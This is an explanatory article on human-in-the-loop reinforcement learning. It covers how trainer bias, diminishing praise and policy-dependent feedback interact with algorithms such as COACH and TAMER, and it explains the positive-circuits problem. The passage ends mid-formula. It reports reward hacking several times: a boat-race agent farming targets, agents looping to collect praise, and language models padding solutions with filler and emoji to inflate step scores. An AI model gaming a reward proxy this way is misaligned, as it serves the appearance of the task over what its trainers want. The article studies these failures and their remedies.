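# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: designing feedback around trainer bias and variance

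## What does it mean to train an agent with human feedback?

Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning trains a program or robot using a person's reactions to its behaviour as some or all of the signal it learns from. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule in advance that assigns a number, the reward, to whatever happens, and the program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) keeps this arrangement but replaces the programmed reward with positive and negative signals from a human trainer. Other researchers use the name more broadly, to include methods in which people compare behaviours, give advice, demonstrate the task or take control. In *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) count ChatGPT among the approach's successes,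 since its developers fitted a model to human judgements and then trained the chatbot to score well on that model.

A programmed reward defines the agent's task, so it is correct by definition. A trainer's signal is only evidence of what the trainer wants, and people give it late, unevenly and sometimes wrongly. How much these errors affect learning depends on how the algorithm uses the signal in its calculations, so those calculations are explained first.

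### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor three squares long, numbered 1 to 3 from the left. Beyond square 3 is a charging dock, and beyond square 1 is a stairwell. The robot can step left or right. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the dock and 0 for every other step. The attempt ends when it reaches the dock or falls down the stairs. The layout is a small example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, with the physical details added.

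The robot's square is its state, and a step is an action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. For example, a robot that tosses a coin on every square has a policy of half left, half right. The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. A state's value, V, is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from that state onwards. The action value, Q, is the same total with the first step fixed. The table gives the action values for a robot that acts as well as possible after its first step.

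| Square | First step | γ = 0 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | right | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 2 | left | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | left | 0 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 3 | right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With γ at 0 the robot is myopic, so only the last step before the dock has any value, and on squares 1 and 2 both directions are equally good. With γ at 1 delay doesn't reduce the reward's value, so on square 2 a step to the left is as good as a step to the right, since the robot can turn round later. With γ at 0.9 the shortest route has the highest value from every square. The choice of γ can also reverse which action is best. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which going left earns a reward of 4 at first and about 14 in all, while going right earns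 10 immediately. Right is better when γ is below 0.6, and left is better when it is above.

The last term is the advantage, Q minus V, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's average behaviour in that state under its current policy. For the coin-tossing robot, with γ at 0.9, square 2 has a value of about 0.38. A step right is worth 0.60 and a step left 0.15, so their advantages are about +0.225 and −0.225. For a robot that already goes right every time, the same step right has an advantage of exactly 0, because it is no better than what the robot does anyway.

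### Why put a person in the loop

The corridor task doesn't need a trainer, because its reward takes one line of code. For most tasks that people care about, the reward is harder to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough approximation tends to produce behaviour that satisfies the approximation without doing what the person wants. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) describes an agent in a boat race that found it could score most by hitting special targets along the track, and did that instead of heading for the finish. A person watching would have seen the problem at once, even without being able to specify the right reward function.

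The other reason to use human feedback is to help the agent explore. An agent that starts with no knowledge has to find the reward by chance before it can learn from it, which can take a very long time when nearly every state gives zero reward. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi write that basic methods can need up to millions of samples. Some of those samples may also be dangerous outside simulation, where a fall down the stairs can damage a robot. A trainer can guide the agent towards the useful part of the space or, as Retzlaff and colleagues note, rule out some actions.

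People can train an agent with several kinds of signal. Praise and blame are positive or negative signals about what the agent has just done. Ratings also show how good or bad it was. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog using a slider from −50 to 50, with labels for praise and treats on one side and for scolding and a mild electric shock on the other. In a comparison, the trainer picks the better of two stretches of behaviour. When giving advice, the trainer names the action to take now. In a demonstration, the trainer performs the task and the agent learns from the performance. In an intervention, the trainer takes the controls partway through, for example as a robot nears the stairs.

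### How a signal changes behaviour

Many of the algorithms in this field learn by policy gradient, which means that they adjust the policy directly. The agent acts, a signal arrives, and the algorithm makes the action more likely if the signal was positive and less likely if it was negative, in proportion to the signal's size. Leaving aside a discount weight on later steps, the update is

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

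In this formula, θ is the policy's adjustable numbers, α is the step size, f is the signal, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gave to action a in state s. The gradient term, marked ∇, is the direction to move θ to make that action more probable. In REINFORCE, the classic version, f is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow the action.

Suppose the robot's behaviour on square 2 depends on a single number θ, and it steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0, it is equally likely to step right or not. It steps right, then right again into the dock, so f is 0.9 for the first step. The gradient is 0.5. With α at 1, θ rises to 0.45 and the probability of stepping right rises from 0.50 to 0.61. A signal of −0.9 for the same step would have lowered that probability to 0.39.

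Engineers usually first subtract a baseline, most often the state's value V, from f. On average, this doesn't change the direction of the update, because the effects of adding a constant to every signal cancel out. It does make individual updates less erratic, which matters more when the signals are noisy. With V subtracted, f becomes an estimate of the advantage. MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on this fact. They treat the trainer's signal as already being an advantage and put it directly into the formula, with no programmed reward.

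### A model that stands in for the trainer

COACH needs a trainer who watches while the agent learns. This works for a behaviour that takes two minutes to teach, but is impractical for a system that needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by training a reward model, a learned function that predicts the trainer's feedback and is then used in the trainer's place. Contractors judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. They compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. The reward model, a neural network, learned to give scores that agreed with their choices. A second network, the policy, learned by ordinary reinforcement learning to earn high scores, and its new behaviour supplied the next clips.

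A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model, turns choices into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability of preferring A is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' points to predict how often one will beat the other. Training estimates the scores from the trainer's choices. If a trainer picks A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, the scores that fit best are about 1 apart. Christiano and colleagues scored each clip by summing the predicted rewards over it. For language models, the score is a single number for a whole answer to a given prompt.

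Comparisons can reveal only differences between scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Adding 5 to every score leaves every predicted choice the same, so the zero point is arbitrary. The formula also assumes that people make mistakes when the options are close and almost never when they are far apart. Christiano and colleagues instead assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice, so the predicted probability can never exceed 95%. Finally, the model requires preferences to be consistent with a single ranking. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this as the main limit of the standard method, because if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences.

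An agent that trains against a reward model for long enough can also find behaviour that scores well because of the model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues describe the usual precaution for language models, which is to penalise a policy for moving far from its starting point.

### Two kinds of error

Write the trainer's signal as a sum:

signal = intended value + systematic error + random error

The intended value is what the signal would be if it expressed exactly what the trainer wants taught. The systematic error is the part that comes back every time the same behaviour does, and it is the trainer's bias. The random error averages zero and scatters from one occasion to the next; its spread is the trainer's variance. If b is the systematic error, σ the standard deviation of the random error and n the number of independent signals, the mean squared error of their average is

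b² + σ²/n

Suppose the bias b is 0.3 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 1. A single signal then has a mean squared error of 1.09, nearly all of it random. Averaging 100 signals reduces the error to 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, and averaging 10,000 reduces it to 0.0901. The first hundred signals remove about nine tenths of the error, but the next 9,900 remove almost nothing, because 0.09 is the square of the bias and more data can't reduce it. Bias becomes the larger source of error at about the eleventh signal. Anyone who pays for feedback by the label should probably work out that point before ordering more.

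Averaging many signals from one trainer cancels their errors only if the errors are independent. A trainer who is irritable for a whole afternoon gives a hundred signals that share an error, and for that afternoon the shared error behaves like bias. With several trainers, individual biases can instead behave like variance. If one trainer scores everything 0.3 too high and another 0.3 too low, asking either of them again won't help, but averaging their scores will.

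On square 2, the coin-tossing robot's true advantages are +0.225 for right and −0.225 for left. Suppose a trainer tries to signal these values but makes a random error with standard deviation 1. One signal for each step ranks right above left only 62% of the time, but averaging a hundred signals for each raises this to 99.9%. Now suppose the trainer also scores left steps, but not right ones, 0.5 too high. Left then averages 0.275 and ranks above right, and collecting more signals makes this wrong ranking more certain.

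### The same error under different rules

Suppose instead that the trainer is generous and adds 0.3 to every signal. The average feedback is now 0.525 for right and 0.075 for left. An algorithm that treats any positive signal as "correct" will on average count both steps as correct, including the one towards the stairs. An algorithm that uses the difference between the two is unaffected, because the difference is still 0.45. The average COACH update on that square also stays the same, for the same reason that the baseline was harmless.

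So the harm a trainer's error does depends on the learning rule, and so does how well a given kind of signal works. Shah and colleagues ran several algorithms in a simulated ten-by-ten grid and gave them one-step rewards, which don't account for later consequences. Q-learning, which estimates long-run totals from such rewards, learned the task. TAMER, an earlier algorithm, learns to predict the trainer's signal and takes whichever action has the highest prediction. It did poorly because it relies on the trainer's signal to account for later consequences, and these rewards didn't.

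MacGlashan and colleagues gave a clearer example using a small wheeled robot with a camera. They wanted it to stay put whenever a pink ball was in view and to drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. Using TAMER, they taught it to stay for the ball with many rapid rewards, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. TAMER had treated the single reward as a new, lower measurement of the value of staying, which pulled its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely, so it does no harm if the trainer's praise shrinks in this way.

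## How do people give feedback to a learning agent?

Unlike TAMER, COACH can handle praise that diminishes as the agent improves, so the choice between them depends partly on whether people's praise does diminish. Researchers have studied this and many other aspects of how people teach by having volunteers teach a simulated learner and recording all their feedback.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, reported what they believed to be the first such study. Eighteen people taught Sophie, a character in a video-game kitchen, to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 possible states, and Sophie learned by Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.75. Trainers could communicate only by dragging a mouse up for a positive message or down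 for a negative one, at any moment and at any strength from −1 to 1. All but one taught the task successfully, but their messages often did not fit the definition of a reward in Q-learning.

### Rewards for the next action

Trainers could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. The instructions described every message as feedback, so these messages should have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the 18 trainers, fewer than half were. In the clearest case, fifteen people praised an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. That object was no progress towards a cake, so the praise makes sense only as a hint to pick it up.

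Q-learning credits a reward to what has just happened, so it can't use a hint about what to do next. If Sophie had just put down the spoon, praise meant to point her to the bowl reinforced putting down the spoon. In interviews, many participants said they had been pointing out the next object. Some had noticed that this "didn't seem to work", and many had stopped clicking on objects by the last quarter of training.

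### More praise than the behaviour earns

On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Thomaz and colleagues found that most people gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of each session, when Sophie was still mostly making mistakes, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the bias. Some people told the researchers they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. The researchers also suspected that people stopped giving negative rewards because these seemed to have no effect, since a Q-learning agent doesn't visibly react to them. Some of the bias may also come from the hints, because a trainer who points at the right object naturally does so with a positive message.

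A high share of praise is a bias only if the behaviour didn't deserve it. Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, controlled for this by fixing the behaviour in advance. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy and pressed one key to praise and another to criticise. Half the recordings showed clear failures, yet people gave on average 1.71 times as much praise as criticism to a robot with a plain face, and 2.65 times as much to one with large, childlike eyes. A failed run can contain some good moments, so accurate feedback needn't be evenly split, but one participant's comment that the robot "is trying his best" suggests that sympathy played a part. The evidence that the cute face increased the ratio is weak (p = 0.061, one-sided test). Eggers and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Knox and Stone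 in which 17% of trainers kept praising an agent that played Tetris terribly.

How an interface collects feedback may matter too. In *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) had 44 people sort crates in virtual reality while a robot moved around them. The participants gave a thumbs up or down for whether the robot kept enough distance. When the system prompted them after every third crate, 93% of answers were positive, compared with 78% when they chose their own moments. They volunteered fewer answers, about five each compared with nine when prompted, but the volunteered answers agreed much better with how safe people later said they had felt. The prompted answers' weaker agreement with those later reports is better evidence of bias than the 93% itself. Coroiu and colleagues point out that the prompt appeared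 just as the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robot also always stopped in time, so its distance was literally sufficient.

### A dog on a garden path

Suppose a woman gives her dog a biscuit for each step it takes along the path towards the house. She may expect the dog to try to earn as many biscuits as it can, or she may expect it to read each biscuit as a message that the step was correct. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) call these possible expectations the reward-maximising and action-feedback hypotheses. A reward-maximising dog values an action by the discounted sum of the feedback for that action and all later ones, while a dog that reads feedback as a message considers only the feedback for the action itself. The two dogs value actions identically if the discount factor γ is 0, so an experiment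 can separate the hypotheses only if γ is above 0 and the task has more than one step.

The experiment used a garden laid out as a three-by-three grid. A path ran up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, and the other four squares were flowerbeds. Participants watched a dog take a step and responded on a scale from −1 to +1, where −1 meant a mild shock, −0.5 scolding, +0.5 praise, and +1 a few treats. In a hypothetical case, the dog walks in a loop while a teacher simply praises each correct step and scolds each wrong one.

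| Step | Movement | Message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up the path | +0.5 |
| 2 | up the path | +0.5 |
| 3 | right, towards the house | +0.5 |
| 4 | down into the flowerbeds | −0.5 |
| 5 | down through the flowerbeds | −0.5 |
| 6 | left, back to the start | +0.5 |

Each message is reasonable, but the dog is back where it began with a total of +1.0. This loop is a positive circuit, meaning that every round gives net positive feedback, and a dog that tries to maximize its total feedback could walk it forever. A teacher who expected such a dog would avoid rewarding the loop overall, for example by giving a full shock for both steps in the flowerbeds, which would exactly cancel the four praises.

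In the first experiment, 39 people each judged all 24 possible steps, with a different dog taking each one. Thirty-six gave net positive reward for the loop, and the mean net reward was +1.20. Most understood how a dog might feel about this, since about nine in ten answered in a questionnaire that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

Ho and colleagues grouped the teachers by their patterns of feedback and found two clusters of 17 people each, with five left over. One cluster praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the action-feedback hypothesis predicts. The other praised any step that kept the dog on the path, even one leading away from the house. Neither hypothesis predicted this second style. It rewards a dog for pacing back and forth, but it might be a way of teaching the dog to stay on the path before teaching it where to go. Most people in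 this cluster had mentioned the house when describing the task beforehand, so they hadn't misunderstood the goal. Only one of the 39 people gave feedback that fitted the reward-maximising hypothesis.

Judging 24 separate dogs isn't much like training one, so in the second experiment 37 people taught a single dog over eight game days. The dog's moves were fixed in advance. It improved until day 5, behaved perfectly on days 6 and 7, and walked the loop on day 8. Fewer people rewarded the loop this time (24 of the 37), and the mean reward fell to +0.67.

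### What the journal paper adds

Four years later, the same researchers published a longer account with several new experiments, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019). The paper begins by reanalysing the data from the 39 teachers. With a different measure of similarity, the two large clusters had 15 and 16 members, so the two styles seem real, but the boundary between them depends on the method. The average message over all 24 steps was −0.03, so these teachers did not favour praise overall. This fits both explanations for Sophie's generous trainers, because a teacher who sees each dog for only one step has no pupil to encourage and never sees a scolding ignored.

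The original scale mixed scolding, which is a message, with electric shocks, which are closer to a plain penalty. To test whether the labels mattered, the researchers gave 40 new people a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and gave another 40 a scale of only scolding and praise. Thirty-six people in the first group and 35 in the second produced a positive circuit.

Three further experiments, with 180 people each, tested whether teachers change their feedback once a learner starts to exploit it. Participants taught learners that responded to their feedback, using six learning algorithms. Four maximised reward, and two were designed to infer what behaviour the teacher wanted. Two of the experiments used virtual dogs, and the third used a virtual four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom without muddying the carpet. People taught every kind of learner to keep to the path. They could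 usually get the learners that inferred the teacher's intent all the way to the goal, but often failed with the reward maximisers, which went back for more praise. Even then, people didn't reduce their praise for the intermediate steps. In the first of these experiments, they gave slightly more of it to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it. A simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house taught all six algorithms to get there, so the task itself wasn't the obstacle.

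These results fit the idea that people use praise to communicate much better than the idea that they use it as a reward. *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, in which people guided a learner's choices among complex concepts, also found that teachers structured their feedback to communicate. But the teachers' persistence in these experiments doesn't prove what they believed, because some may have seen that something was wrong and not known how to fix it within ten short game days. The setting is also very artificial. The correct route is four steps long, the pupils exist only on a screen, and the participants in the first experiment were online workers earning a dollar.

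### Fatigue or weaning

In a study by Thomaz and colleagues, people gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. The researchers had expected trainers to tire of using the mouse, but participants reported giving more feedback once they realised it was working.

Other researchers have mostly seen the opposite. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors to an Amsterdam science museum train an agent to play a Mario game. Their paper, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describes earlier TAMER studies in which people gave copious feedback at the start and very little later. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also report that the amount falls, and that people become less positive. One possible reason for the difference is that Sophie's trainers could stop as soon as they thought the cook was ready, so they may have left before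 the point when other trainers give less feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues note that trainers may taper their feedback because they are tired or because the learner has improved and needs less praise. Ho and colleagues call the second case "weaning". If the learner then makes a mistake, a tired trainer would let it pass, but a trainer who is weaning the learner off praise would still object.

Knox and colleagues (2012) built an agent that deliberately chose worse actions whenever its trainer's feedback slowed down. According to Li and colleagues, this brought the feedback back but made the agent perform worse. The trainers' response suggests that they had not slowed down simply because they were tired.

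The garden path gives similar evidence. In another experiment in the journal paper, 41 people taught a dog that behaved perfectly for seven game days in a row and then walked the loop on day 12. By then praise for a correct step had shrunk steadily to about 0.43, so the first three steps of the loop should have earned about 1.3 in total. Yet Ho and colleagues found that feedback for the whole loop totaled only 0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The last three steps must therefore have received about −1.1, which means people were still punishing the dog for going into the flowerbeds on day 12.

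Fatigue, or at least boredom, also contributes to the decline in feedback. In *REACT*, Candon, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) filmed the faces of 72 people playing a video game with a small robot, and of 40 people having their photographs taken by another robot. In both settings, people's expressions became more muted over the session. The photographer robot chose its jokes and poses by weighted random selection, so people were not reacting less because it was improving. However, the decline was slight, and facial expressions are not deliberate feedback. For deliberate feedback, there seems to be stronger evidence that people give less as the agent improves than that they tire, though none of these experiments measures how much of the decline each cause explains.

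### The same step after different behaviour

Weaning is an example of policy-dependent feedback, in which the signal for the same action changes with how well the agent has been behaving. MacGlashan and colleagues tested for this with their virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Bad dogs walked straight across the green, "alright" dogs avoided it by an unnecessarily long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. The researchers told each participant which kind of dog they had and showed examples. Each dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds, but in the third every dog took the "alright" route. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that round, on the slider from −50 to 50.

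| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| good | −10.8 | −18 |

The square, the step and the goal were the same for all three groups, but the sign of their feedback differed. Most people rewarded the step when it followed bad behaviour, and so was an improvement, while most punished it when it followed anything better. If people had been grading the step itself, the groups should have differed only by chance. The positive mean is the least certain of the three, since it is only just significant on a one-sided test, but the difference between the group that saw bad behaviour and each of the others is well supported (p < 0.01).

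An algorithm such as TAMER assumes that each action in each state has one correct score, so it would average these signals into a score that reflects no trainer's opinion. The advantage fits the signals better because, like them, it falls as the agent's usual behaviour improves. The fit is imperfect, though. When a dog always takes the long route, its first step has an advantage of zero, but people gave it −18.3. Perhaps they were losing patience with a dog that had made the same detour three times.

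The experiment was short and the dog imaginary, so the result may not hold in longer sessions. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined scores that 50 people gave to agents learning three visual games, over five or ten minutes each. In two of the games, the same person gave very different scores to stretches of behaviour that looked nearly the same. Ji and Chen suggest that people reward a beginner for trying and later expect results, which would make their feedback policy-dependent. But their evidence is a set of maps that place similar behaviour close together and colour it by score. The maps don't show when each score was given, so ordinary inconsistency could produce the same mixture of colours.

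### Consistent teachers who disagree

People can also each be consistent and still teach differently from one another. Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, had 36 people score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played Set. In this card game, the player looks for three cards that are all alike or all different in each of four features, such as colour and shape. Everyone agreed on successes, which averaged 9.87, but they disagreed about near misses, such as when the robot found two of the three right cards but its selection broke the rules on most features. Nine people scored only by how many of the right cards the robot had found, seven only by how many features obeyed the rules, and the other 20 by both. A simple formula for each person, using only these two counts, explained an average of 84% of the variation in their scores.

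The researchers then used each person's formula to train a separate neural network on a smaller version of the game. The best network solved all 1,000 new boards and the worst solved 3.2%, though none of these people was careless or wrong about the goal. People who knew more about machine learning didn't produce significantly better networks.

If teachers fall into distinct types, the average of a small group depends heavily on who is in it. Small groups are the norm. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 robot studies from 2020 to 2025 and list ten as pilots with fewer than 25 people and only five as larger. The museum experiment, with 561 visitors, is a rare exception. Participants are also often unusual. Sophie's trainers had above-average experience of machine learning, three quarters of the Set players were students, and Coroiu and colleagues recruited from their own institute.

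### Mistakes and misread lessons

One way to sort these habits is to ask whether the trainer would change the signal after seeing the same behaviour again with time to think. If so, the signal was a mistake. A thumbs up from someone who felt unsafe is probably a mistake, and so is praise given out of sympathy or habit for a run that plainly failed. Asking at better times may help with these mistakes, and collecting more answers will help where the errors are independent.

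A trainer would defend the praise for the empty bowl, the reward for each correct step along the path, the smaller reward for a step the dog has mastered, and the scolding for a good dog that takes a detour. A human pupil would probably understand all of them. They cause problems only when the algorithm treats a hint about what to do next as a judgment of a past action, a message about which action is correct as a reward to maximize, or a comparison with the learner's usual behavior as a fixed score. Collecting more of this feedback doesn't help, because a thousand teachers who praise every step on the path create the same positive circuit as one teacher does.

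Encouragement is harder to classify. A trainer might praise a struggling cooking agent to keep its spirits up, and might well do so again. This would be sensible with a child, but a Q-learning agent has no spirits to keep up, so the praise only raises its estimate of the poor work. The trainer recognises that the work is poor but misunderstands the kind of learner they are teaching. People who kept praising a virtual dog while it circled the garden may have made the same mistake. Rewarding each good step is a reasonable way to start with an unfamiliar animal, but much less reasonable after ten days of watching it turn back at the door.

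## Why can an agent that maximises human praise never finish its task?

The virtual dogs that kept turning back from the house could earn more praise that way, since the praise stopped once they went inside. Many of the tasks that people teach are likewise episodic, meaning that the attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal and the agent earns nothing more from it. If a trainer praises partial progress, an agent that gives enough weight to future praise can earn more by never reaching the goal.

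### A loop worth more than the goal

Suppose a robot can walk round a loop that earns 0.5 per step, or take a route that earns 1 for each of four steps and then 10 for reaching the goal on the fifth. With a discount factor of γ, the two choices are worth

loop = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ)

route = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + 10γ⁴

| γ | Route to the goal | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 5 |
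| 0.95 | 11.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 13.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 14 | no limit |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the route is worth twice as much as the loop. At 0.99, the loop is worth nearly four times as much as the route, so the robot circles forever. The break-even point is about 0.96, and a bigger reward for arriving only raises it. At 0.99 that reward would have to be about 48 instead of 10, and at 1 no finite reward is large enough.

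*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) calls this the positive circuits problem. Most teachers in the garden path task had created a loop of actions that gave the agent a net positive reward. To avoid this, a teacher has to make sure that no loop anywhere in the task does so, which is hard to keep track of while giving a robot feedback.

The usual settings for reinforcement learning make the problem worse. Programmers who write their own rewards rarely set γ below 0.9, and they normally set it to 1 for episodic tasks with a goal. Knox and Stone noticed that researchers who used human feedback had mostly chosen lower values, such as 0.7 or 0.75, though nobody had remarked on the pattern. One project, which trained the controller of a prosthesis, used 0.99, but its time steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away was discounted to 13% of its value.

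### How often trainers create these loops

The problem depends on trainers giving more praise than punishment, so Knox and Stone first looked at records of 46 people who had taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward, and the other had given equal amounts. The tendency was even stronger than in the cake-baking study. Of the 27 Tetris trainers, eight had agents that couldn't clear ten lines in a game, but they too gave more praise than punishment.

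The car had to rock back and forth between two hills to get out of a valley. Nineteen people had taught it using TAMER, which learned a reward model from each person's feedback. Knox and Stone held these models fixed and trained new agents on each one at 15 discount factors, cutting off any attempt that lasted 400 steps. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, meaning that the trained car never got out. At 0.99, 18 of them did. Yet with every model, the agent collected more predicted praise per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the agents trained at 1, and all five were driving in circuits. Agents trained at 1 often drove well for a while before their performance collapsed, so a short test might not have revealed the problem.

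However, these 19 people had taught a myopic agent and may have adapted their praise to it. Knox and Stone therefore ran a live study in which online workers taught a robot frog to find water in a maze of 30 squares. The shortest route took 19 steps. Knox and Stone assigned each trainer an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Trainers pressed one key for reward and another for punishment.

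The agents used a new algorithm, VI-TAMER, which runs two processes side by side. TAMER turns the key presses into a reward model, R. Meanwhile, a standard planning method called value iteration works out what each square is worth under that model by repeating

V(s) ← max over a of [R(s, a) + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the square that action a leads to. It did this for every square about 40 times per step. The agent therefore acted almost optimally for whatever reward model it had at the time, so its failures came from the objective and not from poor planning.

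Agents reached the goal less often as the discount factor rose. The difference between discount factors of 0 and 1 was highly significant (p = 0.0006), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 was not. At each discount factor, every agent that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of praise to punishment than any agent that did. Positive circuits predict this pattern, which would be very odd if praise followed performance.

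After training, 35 of the 42 reward models contained at least one positive circuit. These included all ten from people who taught a fully myopic agent, which never adds up the rewards around a loop. So 35 is the number of agents that would circle at a discount factor of 1, not the number that did.

Some trainers did adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and 1, most gave more punishment than praise, and one person in the 0.9 group reported that only the punishment key "worked". Ho and colleagues saw much less adaptation with their virtual dogs. But the 0.99 and 1 groups had only seven trainers each, and across the whole study, half of those who mostly punished still left a positive circuit.

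### Making the agent short-sighted

The easiest remedy is to lower the discount factor, and Knox and Stone recommend myopic learning for current applications. With a discount factor of 0, the robot in the example compares a reward of 1 with a reward of 0.5 and takes the route. However, the trainer then has to teach every move. The reward model captures how the trainer wants the task done but not its goal, so an agent whose usual route is blocked can't use the goal to find another.

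When success has its own reward, an agent can be short-sighted about praise and still plan ahead for success. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, did this with small language models solving maths problems. They rewarded correct answers and added a reward model's score for each step of the working. Most steps scored above zero, so a model could earn more by adding steps, and it learned to pad its solutions with single words and even emoji. After one pass through the training data, it solved 11.2% of a set of test problems, compared with 30.6% for a model rewarded only for correct answers.

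Their fix, called Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. When the algorithm adds up future rewards, the later scores cancel, leaving only the current step's score and the reward for a correct answer. Accuracy recovered to 30.7% with Delta alone, and to 31.4% with Delta and a second fix that lowers the scores. So Delta removed the harm, but the step scores then contributed very little.

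Software labelled the steps used to train that reward model, but the same problem can occur with human labels. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on people's judgements of individual steps. When they summed its scores in the usual way, training pushed the language model towards producing preliminary thinking, which scored well, without solving the task. They replaced the sum with the lowest score among the remaining steps, so that extra good steps could not increase the reward.

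Another option is to withdraw the praise partway through training. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained a model to edit film trailers, with an AI judge scoring each turn. When those scores counted equally throughout training, 44.1% of the final model's runs hit a limit before the task was finished, compared with 0.3% for a model trained only on the quality of the result. Phasing the scores out reduced this to 6.2% and gave the best edits overall. The researchers compared each score with those of other attempts at the same turn, which would have cancelled out simple generosity from the judge, so this isn't quite a positive circuit.

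### Lowering every signal

A designer could also correct for generosity directly, by subtracting a fixed amount from every signal. In the example, subtracting 0.6 changes the loop's reward to −0.1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the loop then has a return of −10 and the route about 10.6, so the robot heads for the goal.

Subtracting too much is dangerous. Suppose there is also a stairwell one step away, and the trainer gives −1 for falling into it. If the designer subtracts 4 from every signal, the fall is worth −5 and the route about −6.1, so the robot chooses the fall to end the attempt. In this example any deduction between about 0.4 and 3.7 works, but to find those limits the designer must know how generous the trainer is and where every loop and stairwell is. Knox and Stone reject purely negative reward because it is safe only if the designer already knows that every possible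 ending is good.

Even then, a low discount factor can keep the agent from reaching the goal. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example where the five steps to a goal carry penalties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while moving back and forth near the start carries a penalty of 1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted penalty is 11.4 for the route to the goal and 10 for moving back and forth forever, so the best policy is to stay near the start. A designer who lowers both the discount factor and the rewards could therefore create a new loop.

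### Rewarding progress

Programmers had met the same problem with bonuses they wrote themselves. In a 1998 experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus for ever. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a form of bonus that rules this out, now known as potential-based shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

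F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

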